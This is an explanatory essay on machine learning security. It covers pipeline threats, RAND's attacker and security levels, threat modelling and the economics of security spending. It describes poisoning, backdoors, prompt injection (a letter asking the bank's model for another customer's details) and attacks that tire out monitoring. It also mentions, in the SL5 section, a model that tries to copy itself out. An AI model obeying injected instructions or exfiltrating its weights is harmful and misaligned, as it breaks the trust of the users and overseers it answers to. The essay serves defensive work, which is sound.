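# Security tools and practices in machine learning development, and why spending on them is put off

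## What has to be protected in a machine learning system

Machine learning produces software by fitting a large set of numbers to examples, instead of having a programmer write out the rules. The product is a model, such as a spam filter or a chatbot, and the fitted numbers are its weights. The weights determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Machine learning security means protecting the weights, and the data, code and machines they depend on, from unauthorized access and changes. Part of this is ordinary computer security, because models run on ordinary computers. The rest is adversarial machine learning, a younger field that studies attacks that exploit a model's dependence on data.

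### From raw data to a running service

Suppose a company builds a language model that sorts a bank's incoming letters and drafts replies. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides such a project into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and illustrates the danger at each with invented attacks. The stages can be grouped roughly into data collection, training, storage, release and serving.

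The company first gathers several years of letters, cleans them and labels each with its topic. Anyone who steals this collection gets names, account numbers and complaints. Someone with write access to it can do damage that is harder to notice. In one of the guide's examples, an attacker slips forged messages into the training set of a spam filter, and the finished filter lets malicious email through. In another, a configuration file specifies that half the training examples come from each of two sources. An attacker, probably an insider, leaves the data unaltered but changes the split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully checked source. The change may set off no alarm, because every item still passes validation. An attacker can also stop the project by deleting the collection or locking it with ransomware.

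Few companies train a language model from scratch. The engineers are more likely to download an existing one from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the bank's letters. To do this, they install dependencies (software packages by other people), write scripts and rent machines with graphics processors. The data, code, packages and machines used to turn letters into a model make up the training pipeline, and an attacker can get in through any of them. OpenSSF describes a data scientist who installs a tampered charting package to watch a training run. The package also exfiltrates the training data, meaning that it copies the data to an outsider without permission. An attacker might instead publish a tampered model on a hub and wait for somebody to fine-tune it, or corrupt the test data so that a bad model passes. An intruder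 who only wants the processors can use them for other work, which delays the company's own jobs and adds to its bill.

The finished weights go into storage, along with the copies that the pipeline saved during training. A thief then needs only one file to steal the model. In one scenario, an insider replaces that file with subtly modified weights just before a scheduled retraining. The new file looks valid, and the change carries over into the retrained model. If an intruder deletes every copy, the company has to pay for the training run again.

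At release, automated scripts package the model and send it to the machines that will run it, or to a hub for others to download. An attacker who controls those scripts can send customers a forged model or an old version with a known weakness, which serves the attacker just as well. Breaking the scripts can also delay an urgent repair. One defence is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source and build process that produced a file. OpenSSF points out that signatures work only if somebody verifies them.

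An inference server (the software and hardware that run a trained model) then loads the weights and answers requests, usually through an API, which is an interface that other programs call. The bank's current letters now pass through this server, so an attacker could steal confidential letters as well as the weights. Doctored letters can produce wrong answers, and a flood of requests that need heavy computation can make the service too slow to use. Attackers can also target the monitoring. OpenSSF describes a hypothetical attacker who sends harmless but statistically odd inputs until the operators get used to the alarms and miss a real failure. Many teams also retrain the model on what the server receives, which lets outsiders write part of the training data.

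### The assets

A model's weights are the most concentrated thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains that they embody the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that went into the model, so a thief gets all of these at once. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy of GPT-4. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the files. The largest models take up terabytes, and an egress limit, a cap on how much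 data can leave a protected network in a given time, can make removing that much data very slow.

Training data may be secret, like the bank's letters, or scraped from public websites. Keeping scraped data secret does little good, but the company still has to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. It also has to know that nobody has tampered with its code, which includes the scripts that clean data and score models as well as the training program. A change to the code affects every model the pipeline produces afterwards.

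Research know-how is harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The paper cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Know-how is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A thief who steals weights has one working model immediately, while stolen know-how can improve every model he trains later, if he has the processors, data and engineers to use it. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

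Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system. Their value lies only in what they open, which in a training pipeline may be nearly everything: the data store, the rented machines and the account that publishes to the hub. Computing capacity is also an asset, because graphics processors are expensive and a thief can use or resell time on them without touching the model. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also includes people, because staff with privileged access directly affect the security of everything else.

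### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm to these assets by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same division for attacks on models, but follows its field in using the term "privacy" for confidentiality.

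Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Stealing the weights breaches it, and so does membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Integrity means that data and software are as their owner intended. The forged messages in the spam filter's training set violate it, even though the attacker learns nothing and the filter keeps running. Availability means that users can get the service when they need it. An energy-latency attack undermines it with inputs designed to use as much computing time as possible, and anyone who can send the model requests can carry it out.

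A developer may want one of these properties and not another. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. Integrity matters at least as much as before, because thousands of people may run the file and each of them needs the version the developer released, not one that somebody altered on the hub. The developer must therefore still guard the credentials that allow a new upload.

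### Ordinary attacks and attacks on learning

Many threats to a bank's machine learning model also apply to its payroll system. Criminals steal keys, exploit unpatched servers and find storage left open to the internet. Other attacks work only because the model learned its behaviour from data. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks partly by what the attacker must control.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What happens |
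|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Control of some of the training data | The trained model misbehaves, either generally or on chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Usually control of some training data and of later inputs | The model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger |
| Manipulated input (evasion) | Control of an input to the finished model | A small change, often invisible to people, produces a wrong answer |
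| Model extraction | Permission to send queries | The answers give away information about the model, sometimes enough to build an imitation |

An attacker can try to poison training data without controlling its labels. Even a customer who only writes letters, and never sees how the company files them, can attempt this clean-label poisoning. Manipulated inputs have also become easier to write since models began to read text. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a document, and the model follows them as though they came from its operator. For example, a letter to the bank could include a line asking for another customer's details.

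A system needs defences against both kinds of attack because defences against one don't stop the other. Someone can copy a model through its outputs by sending well-formed queries to a fully patched server. A model that resists every manipulated input can still be stolen as a file with an administrator's password. Attackers can also combine the two, for instance by using a stolen key to reach the data store and poison the data. The likelihood of each kind of attack depends on whether the attacker is an amateur or a state, but both are possible in either case.

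Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so most protections are trusted only because they have worked in trials so far. The practical consequence, according to OpenSSF, is that many defences only make a successful attack less likely, which is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of manipulated inputs and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 500 attempts, the chance is above 99%.

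Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that older cybersecurity practice alone cannot deal with the threats to advanced AI systems. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security products or services, so the technical argument about proofs is the better reason to believe this conclusion.

People who build these systems do not always distinguish attacks on the model from conventional security threats. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and asked them to draw their own pipelines and mark the threats. Many blurred the two, for example by mentioning manipulated inputs and cryptographic keys in the same sentence. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 12 had taken courses in machine learning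 and about half had a similar background in security. Thirteen listed performance among their company's goals for AI, and six listed security. The sample is small, contains no large company and predates current chatbots, so these proportions may not hold for the big developers. The practitioners tended to think about whole workflows with several components, while academic research has mostly studied a single model in isolation. Their broader view is useful because an intruder can attack any part of the workflow.

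### How this differs from conventional software

In some formats, a model file can contain executable code, although people tend to think of it as just data. Loading a model involves deserialisation, which turns a stored file back into objects in memory. A file in Python's widely used pickle format can include instructions that the computer runs during this process. Opening a model from a stranger can therefore run that person's code, with access to whatever the engineer who opened it can reach. A model scanner inspects a file for such code before anyone loads it. General-purpose code checkers are less help because their usual rules may miss an unsafe method of saving models.

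Weights pose a different difficulty because nobody can review them line by line. An experienced programmer reading source code has a fair chance of spotting an instruction that admits anyone who types a certain password. The equivalent in a large model is a pattern spread over billions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. OpenSSF expects security teams to fall back on indirect methods such as adversarial testing, and warns that current tools for explaining a model's decisions have limited ability to reveal hidden backdoors. Testing finds a backdoor only if the tester happens on the trigger, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10²⁰ different five-word sequences.

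A company can make its test results hard to fake, though this doesn't make the model easier to understand. OpenSSF suggests running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep data and code hidden from the machine's operator. The environment then issues a signed record that links the model, the test data and the score, so nobody can misreport the result afterward.

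A conventional software company can often keep its programmers away from customers' records, but people who train models have to look at the data, move it between machines and run large jobs on shared processors. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends isolating training environments and giving each person the least access the job requires, which is standard advice but awkward to follow when the job is exploratory. Some broad access is given out of habit, though. RAND's 2024 study of model weights found that most uses of a model do not need unrestricted read access to the full file, so a company can let its staff run the model through an interface that makes copying difficult. Access to the architecture is harder to restrict because many researchers and engineers need to know its details.

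Researchers also change their tools constantly. A new experiment may call for a new package, dataset or somebody else's model, and the person choosing it is often a data scientist. Data scientists know less about security on average than conventional software developers, according to OpenSSF. Frequent retraining produces updates too fast for anyone to review each by hand, and an attacker can feed in bad data slowly enough that no single version looks wrong. One precaution is to try unfamiliar code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop the code from reaching anything outside it. But a realistic experiment usually needs real training data, and often a connection to download more packages, and giving the sandbox both makes it much less protective.

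## Choosing which attackers to defend against

No developer can stop every possible attacker, so a security team has to decide which ones it will try to stop. Threat modelling is the usual way to do this. The team works out who might attack the system, what they would want and how they could get it, then compares the answers with the defences it already has. The work takes five steps:

1. List the assets and every place that holds a copy of them.
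2. For each asset, list who would want it and roughly what they could spend to get it.
3. Trace the routes by which those people could reach it.
4. Choose the strongest attacker the company intends to stop, and with it a target level of security.
5. Record every route that the present defences leave open, and name someone to close it.

In the first step, the company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a bank's letters will probably find more copies of the letters than it expected, perhaps on a laptop or in a storage folder left over from an experiment. Every copy matters because a thief will take whichever is easiest to reach. The answers in the second step differ by asset. Nobody needs to steal the downloaded model, which is free, but a criminal could hold the letters to ransom, and someone who wants cheap computing cares only about the rented machines.

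### Tracing the routes

For the third step, a team can use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, groups the techniques by tactic. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. The team picks an asset and combines techniques into a plausible sequence for attacking it.

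An attack on the bank's letters could start with a supply chain compromise, in which someone uploads a tampered model to a hub. When an engineer loads the file, the code hidden in it runs. The code finds a cloud key on the engineer's machine, uses the key to open the data store and sends the letters to a server the attacker controls. At each stage, the team asks which of its controls would block the attacker or raise an alarm. If no control would do either at any stage, the team adds the route to its record of gaps.

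Writing out several attack routes also shows which steps they share. A tampered charting package gets in differently from a malicious model file, but it also has to send the data out. Restricting outgoing connections could stop both attacks, so it may be worth more than a tool that only inspects model files.

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) uses the ATLAS catalogue and US federal standards to identify AI-specific threats and then select security controls in proportion to the risk. ATLAS is less helpful on bribery and burglary. RAND's study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drew on ATLAS but organised its own list of attacks differently and included attacks that don't involve computers.

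### RAND's attackers and levels

The RAND list has 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- AI-specific attacks, such as imitating a model from its answers
- gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach, for example by eavesdropping
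- getting physical access to machines
- attacking through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates

Attack vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable, mentioned by RAND, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

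Few attackers can use all 38 attack vectors. RAND therefore sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and existing access available for a single operation. Each category has a matching security level.

| Attacker | Rough upper scale of one operation | Who this includes | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
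| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | SL4 |
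| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The steps between attacker levels are uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. A state may be able to do more than these budgets suggest, because it has often built tools and gained access for earlier operations and can reuse them at little extra cost.

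To match defences to attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts and had them score how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. If a vector scores above 1 for a category, the matching security level includes measures against it. Eight vectors score 1 for every category up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has no reason to fear states doesn't need to defend against those eight. A low score is less reassuring for a company with many enemies, because the score applies to each attempt separately.

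The levels are cumulative. SL1 consists largely of protections that come with modern platforms and cloud services, plus basic password and access rules. At SL2 the company applies industry best practice everywhere, but the level does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders and assumes that an attacker has some unexpected access or knowledge. At SL4 the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

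Strong security on one route does not make up for weak security on another. If a company has excellent network security but leaves a backup of its weights unguarded, an attacker can steal the backup. RAND puts syndicates and insiders together in SL3 because they cost about the same to defend against, but the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company that has dealt with outside hackers may therefore still have most of its work on insiders to do.

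The scale also leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection, because RAND designed it for theft of weights. A developer could therefore reach SL4 and still train its next model on poisoned data.

### Levels for know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, their term for the research know-how described in the previous section. They kept the five attacker categories and the nine groups of vectors, and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They list 44 vectors and describe 38 as inherited and six as new, including shoulder surfing, leaks by former employees and drawing an idea out of someone in conversation. But the inherited vectors differ from the 2024 list. For example, password cracking and model distillation were removed and seduction was added, so the two totals are a poor measure of how much the danger has grown.

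A company can keep model weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks. It can't restrict research ideas in the same way, because its researchers need them to work, and the ideas are spread across people and documents and are often small enough to pass on in conversation. A photograph of a screen or an overheard call may be enough to steal an insight, whereas it is usually only a small part of a plot to steal weights.

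Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of who may enter, and ISL4 separates them cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. This severely constrains research, which often advances when somebody combines ideas from two areas. The 20 specialists who contributed to the study mostly agreed that such measures improve security and burden research, but they disagreed about when the benefit justified the burden.

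The specialists judged that even OC1 amateurs could feasibly attack through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), former employees and tampered software. An internal coding assistant can also reveal an idea to an employee who has no permission to see it. A company that worries only about attacks by states may overlook these weaknesses.

A developer can set different security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

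### Two companies, different first steps

The table applies the five steps to the company with the bank's letters, assumed here to have 30 employees, and to a frontier developer (one whose models are among the most capable in existence) that keeps its weights secret. The targets in the table are judgements, and other teams could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | 30-person firm fine-tuning an open-weight model | Frontier developer with secret weights |
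|---|---|---|
| Main assets | The letters, the credentials that open them, and the fine-tuned weights, which may reveal parts of the letters | The weights, the know-how behind them, and the systems that train the next model |
| Likely attackers | Criminals after data or a ransom (OC1 and OC2); an employee with access to the letters | States (OC4 and OC5), industrial spies, crime syndicates and insiders |
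| Routes to trace first | Stolen passwords, unpatched software, open storage, tampered packages and models | All nine groups, including bribery, suppliers and physical access |
| Target | SL2, plus a few SL3 measures against insiders who handle the letters | SL3 on every route as soon as possible, then SL4, with early planning for SL5 |
| First controls | Multifactor login, prompt updates, fewer copies of the letters and fewer people who can read them, tested backups | A complete inventory of weight copies, a few monitored servers to hold them, interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it, an insider programme |
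| Main gap to record | Who can still open the letters after leaving the firm | Which people, suppliers and machines can still reach a full copy |

Both the frontier developer and the small firm need multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The frontier developer should have had it for years, but the small firm may not have it yet. The small firm would waste money on radio shielding or on hiding a base model that anybody can download. If the frontier developer copied the small firm's plan, it would be vulnerable to an engineer who has legitimate access and someone to sell to.

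The small firm also has to adapt the method, because its main asset is customer data and RAND's levels are about protecting model weights. It can use the attacker categories and the general measures in SL2, but it needs its own controls for the letters. Its contracts or the law may also require more than the threat model does.

RAND generally advises finishing one security level properly before spending on the next. But it says a company that needs several levels within a few years should start the slowest items early. This exception probably applies to the frontier developer, since a secure building can take years to plan and construct.

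### What level have developers reached?

Outsiders mostly have to guess which security levels AI companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some seemed to be much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies' security staff, so she is better placed to guess than most. But she presented the estimate as her own and said that nobody had stated the levels publicly. A former member of Anthropic's security team also argued, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the companies were not yet as secure as they needed to be.

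A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, says frontier companies are broadly at SL3. Its footnote to this claim gives RAND's definition of SL3 but no evidence that the companies meet it. The essay gives more detail on Anthropic, whose February 2026 Risk Report described two relevant controls. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits how fast data can leave. It enforces that limit in the network, but SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. So a company can have some SL4 controls without having reached SL4.

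The same essay lists recent failures at Anthropic. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model too early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, unauthorized users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. The essay does not report that anyone took weights, so these incidents don't show what security level protects them. Still, RAND expects a company at SL2 to address configuration errors and supplier access.

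Companies have published somewhat more about their aims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compares twelve developers' policies and lists the protection of weights among their common elements. Google DeepMind's policy has recommended protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. It has recommended about SL4 for a model that could largely replace human AI researchers, but even SL4 is not meant to stop the most determined states.

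### Defining SL5, and doubting it

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also acknowledges that current best practice falls short, and expects that, on the present path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The institute hosts the task force, whose first draft standard appeared in March 2026. That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out what a company must begin now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is only possible if the buildings and hardware already exist.

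The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside. It contains weight enclaves, smaller areas that hold the most sensitive models and run only tested and signed code. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted drives. These restrictions could rule out training one model across distant sites, because the machines have to exchange large amounts of data.

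Parts of the design depend on things that don't yet exist. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect a model even from the computer they are plugged into, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's processor for some of the protection. The draft also doesn't settle whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in incoming data. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves the specific defences to a later version.

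RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over SL4 and SL5. A few believed that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement because most attacks by well-resourced states never become known, according to national security experts RAND spoke to. RAND itself writes cautiously that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, and only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

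The sceptics may be right about OC5, but that is a weak reason to stop at SL3. The most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, and many measures that might fail against a top-priority operation would still obstruct a standard one. Gekker and colleagues consider state threats too large for any company to handle alone, so a developer that sets SL5 as its target should also record which parts of that target depend on a government.

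### When a level is only a label

Each of RAND's security levels describes both an outcome and a benchmark. At SL3, the outcome is that crime syndicates and insiders will probably fail, and the benchmark is a list of the minimum measures that experts think a system needs to achieve that. A company can complete the list and still lose its weights through a badly configured server, and RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company can also claim the outcome without showing that it has taken any of the measures.

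*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes several security claims that the companies did little to support. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but, according to the post, gave no substantive account of its security and did not say which attackers it could stop. Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2, which the post considers credible although the company did not justify it. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Taken literally, this covers the crime syndicates in OC3, and the post considers it very implausible. Outsiders cannot check any of these claims from the wording alone. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important tasks in AI security, which suggests that there is not yet a settled way to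 check such claims.

The framework also does not specify which level a company ought to have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It helps a company work out what it would need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but not whether the insight deserves that protection. They do not rank the measures within a level either, so two companies with the same target may sensibly start in different places. The choice of target depends on how much harm a theft would do, who would suffer it and how likely a capable attacker is to try.

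A team can avoid overstating its security level by recording its gaps as routes an attacker could take. The claim "We are at SL3" is hard to disprove, but somebody can retest a claim such as "An engineer acting alone cannot copy the full weights from any server or backup, and a hired team tried and failed in June." Finding a forgotten backup that the engineer could copy would disprove it.

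## Deciding how much to spend

A team that has recorded its open attack routes may not have the money to close them all. The expected loss from a breach is its probability multiplied by what it would cost, and closing a route is worth the money if it reduces that loss by more than the work costs. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turned this comparison into a model that economists still use as a starting point.

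### The Gordon and Loeb model

The model deals with one "information set" at a time, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, reads the term broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, so a bank's letters or a model's weights would also fit. The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more on security.
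- L is the loss in dollars if the breach happens.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v), the breach function, is the probability of a breach after the firm has spent z.

In the original paper, v is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and L is the loss from a successful attack, reduced to account for the chance that nobody attempts one. A later practical guide, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), more simply defines v as the overall probability of a breach and L as the full loss. The examples below use the guide's definitions. With either set of definitions, vL is the expected loss without extra spending.

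Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always makes a breach less likely, but that each dollar helps less than the one before. The probability can get as close to zero as the firm likes without reaching it. Spending z therefore has an expected net benefit of

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The firm should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the reduction is exactly a dollar. This stopping point satisfies −S_z(z, v)L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. If even the first dollar reduces expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

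To get further, Gordon and Loeb had to choose particular breach functions. They tried two families:

- In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. The best spending, as a share of vL, can be at most (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). That is 25% when β = 1 and about 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows.
- In the second, S = v^(αz+1). The share is (ln x)/x, where x = −αvL ln v, and this also peaks at 1/e.

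For both families, then, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, vL. A firm with a 30% chance of losing $20 million has an expected loss of $6 million, so its ceiling is about $2.2 million. Applying the percentage to the full loss, L, would give $7.4 million, which is more than the firm expects to lose if it does nothing.

In the second family, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm may do better to spend its money elsewhere. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with L at $400,000, no spending is worthwhile if v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. They mention a company trying to sell one of its businesses, where so many people could leak the news that even mild secrecy may cost too much. Research know-how that dozens of engineers discuss every day may be similar.

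The 37% ceiling does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption that every dollar helps less than the one before. A monitoring system, for instance, may achieve almost nothing until the firm also pays someone to read the alerts. Hausken found that when returns first rise and then fall, the firm should spend nothing at low vulnerability, and the best amount jumps to a positive sum at intermediate vulnerability. With constant returns, the firm should spend either nothing or the maximum.

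Willemson then showed that the best spending can exceed that ceiling even under all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. The counterexample starts from S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the amount that would remove the threat completely. The best spending can then approach 50% of expected loss, or 100% if one technical condition on the smoothness of the function is relaxed. In an extreme case, if spending $5.9 million would certainly remove an expected loss of $6 million, and spending half as much would do only half the good, the firm should spend the full amount. Some security work is a bit like this. Deleting every unneeded copy of a dataset permanently removes the risk of theft from those copies, but if the firm deletes only half of them, a thief can still steal the data from the rest.

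Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other breach functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. The 37% figure is a reasonable check on a budget, but a team that exceeds it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### A worked case

Suppose a firm is about to launch an assistant trained on its customers' documents. It estimates a 30% chance of a serious breach and a $20 million loss to itself if one occurs, so its expected loss is $6 million. It uses the simplest breach function in the first family, S = v/(αz + 1), with α = 1 per $1 million. These figures are invented.

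With this α, the first million dollars halves the breach probability to 15% and saves $3 million of expected loss. The second million reduces the probability to 10% and saves only another $1 million, which just pays for itself. The best stopping point must therefore lie between one and two million. Applying the stopping rule gives αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, and so

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α = √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45

The firm should spend about $1.45 million, or 24% of its initial expected loss. This lowers the breach probability to about 12% and the expected loss to about $2.45 million. After subtracting the spending, the firm is $2.1 million better off than if it had spent nothing.

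So far L includes only what the firm itself would lose. If its customers would lose another $60 million from fraud and exposed secrets, the total loss is $80 million. The same formula now gives √24 − 1, so the best spending for the firm and its customers together is about $3.9 million, and the breach probability falls to about 6%. The firm has no financial reason to go that far, because the last $2.45 million of spending would mostly protect other people. The customers' loss is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the one who decides. By stopping at $1.45 million, the firm leaves itself and its customers about $2.45 million worse off in total than they could be. (The two figures are the same only because of the numbers chosen here.)

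Security work can also delay a launch. If any serious programme would postpone this one and cost the firm $4 million in sales, the firm's net gain of $2.1 million becomes a loss of $1.9 million, so it skips the work entirely. For the firm and its customers together, spending $3.9 million would gain $15.2 million without the delay and about $11 million with it. The second figure treats the $4 million as the full social cost of the delay. That cost could be lower if rivals pick up some of the sales, or higher if customers miss having the product.

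The firm has calculated its own costs and benefits correctly. It would skip the security work even if its managers fully understood the danger, because most of the benefit goes to customers, who can seldom judge a supplier's security well enough to pay extra for it.

### When a partner is the weak point

A firm's risk also depends on the security of the companies it shares data and access with. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

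Their numerical example also applies to a firm that shares its letters with a labelling contractor. Each company has a 20% chance of causing a breach of its own, and can eliminate that risk by spending $185,000. A company that doesn't spend the money also has a 10% chance of passing a breach on to its partner. A breach costs the victim $1 million, and a second breach does no further damage. The table shows each company's expected cost, including security.

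| | Contractor invests | Contractor does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | $185,000 each | Firm $285,000, contractor $200,000 |
| Firm does not invest | Firm $200,000, contractor $285,000 | $280,000 each |

If the contractor invests in protection, the firm should too, because it would pay $185,000 with protection and $200,000 without it. If the contractor does not invest, neither should the firm, because it would pay $285,000 with protection and $280,000 without it. Protection is worth less to the firm in the second case because the same loss could still reach it through the contractor. Two outcomes are therefore stable, either both companies investing or neither doing so, and each company pays $95,000 more if neither invests.

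This problem is easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement. Here, once one company has invested in security, the other saves money by doing the same, so a believable promise to invest may be enough to persuade it. A firm about to share data could put the promise in the contract and ask for evidence that the contractor has kept it.

Kunreuther and Heal argue that in a network where one compromised computer can easily expose the rest, an owner's incentive to secure a machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a related result for organisations that run AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as giving answers. If breaches can spread between these organisations, each spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall is larger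 when a breach could spread further. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative.

### More capable AI and attackers who adapt

A firm that deploys AI widely changes its own vulnerability, which Gordon and Loeb take as given. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending that deployment. The result depends on the AI's capability, θ, multiplied by the severity of a breach, λ.

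If λθ is 1 or less, the firm does best to keep its ordinary security and spend nothing on dedicated AI defence, which would cost more than it saved. Above that threshold, the best defence per unit of deployment is √(λθ) − 1, which is one unit when λθ = 4 and two units when λθ = 9. A firm that upgrades to a more capable model therefore needs more protection everywhere it uses the model.

The upgrade can even make it sensible to use AI less. When λ is above 1, the best amount of deployment falls as capability rises until θ equals λ, and then increases. If the firm instead limits the damage from a breach, for example by separating its data stores, it can deploy more.

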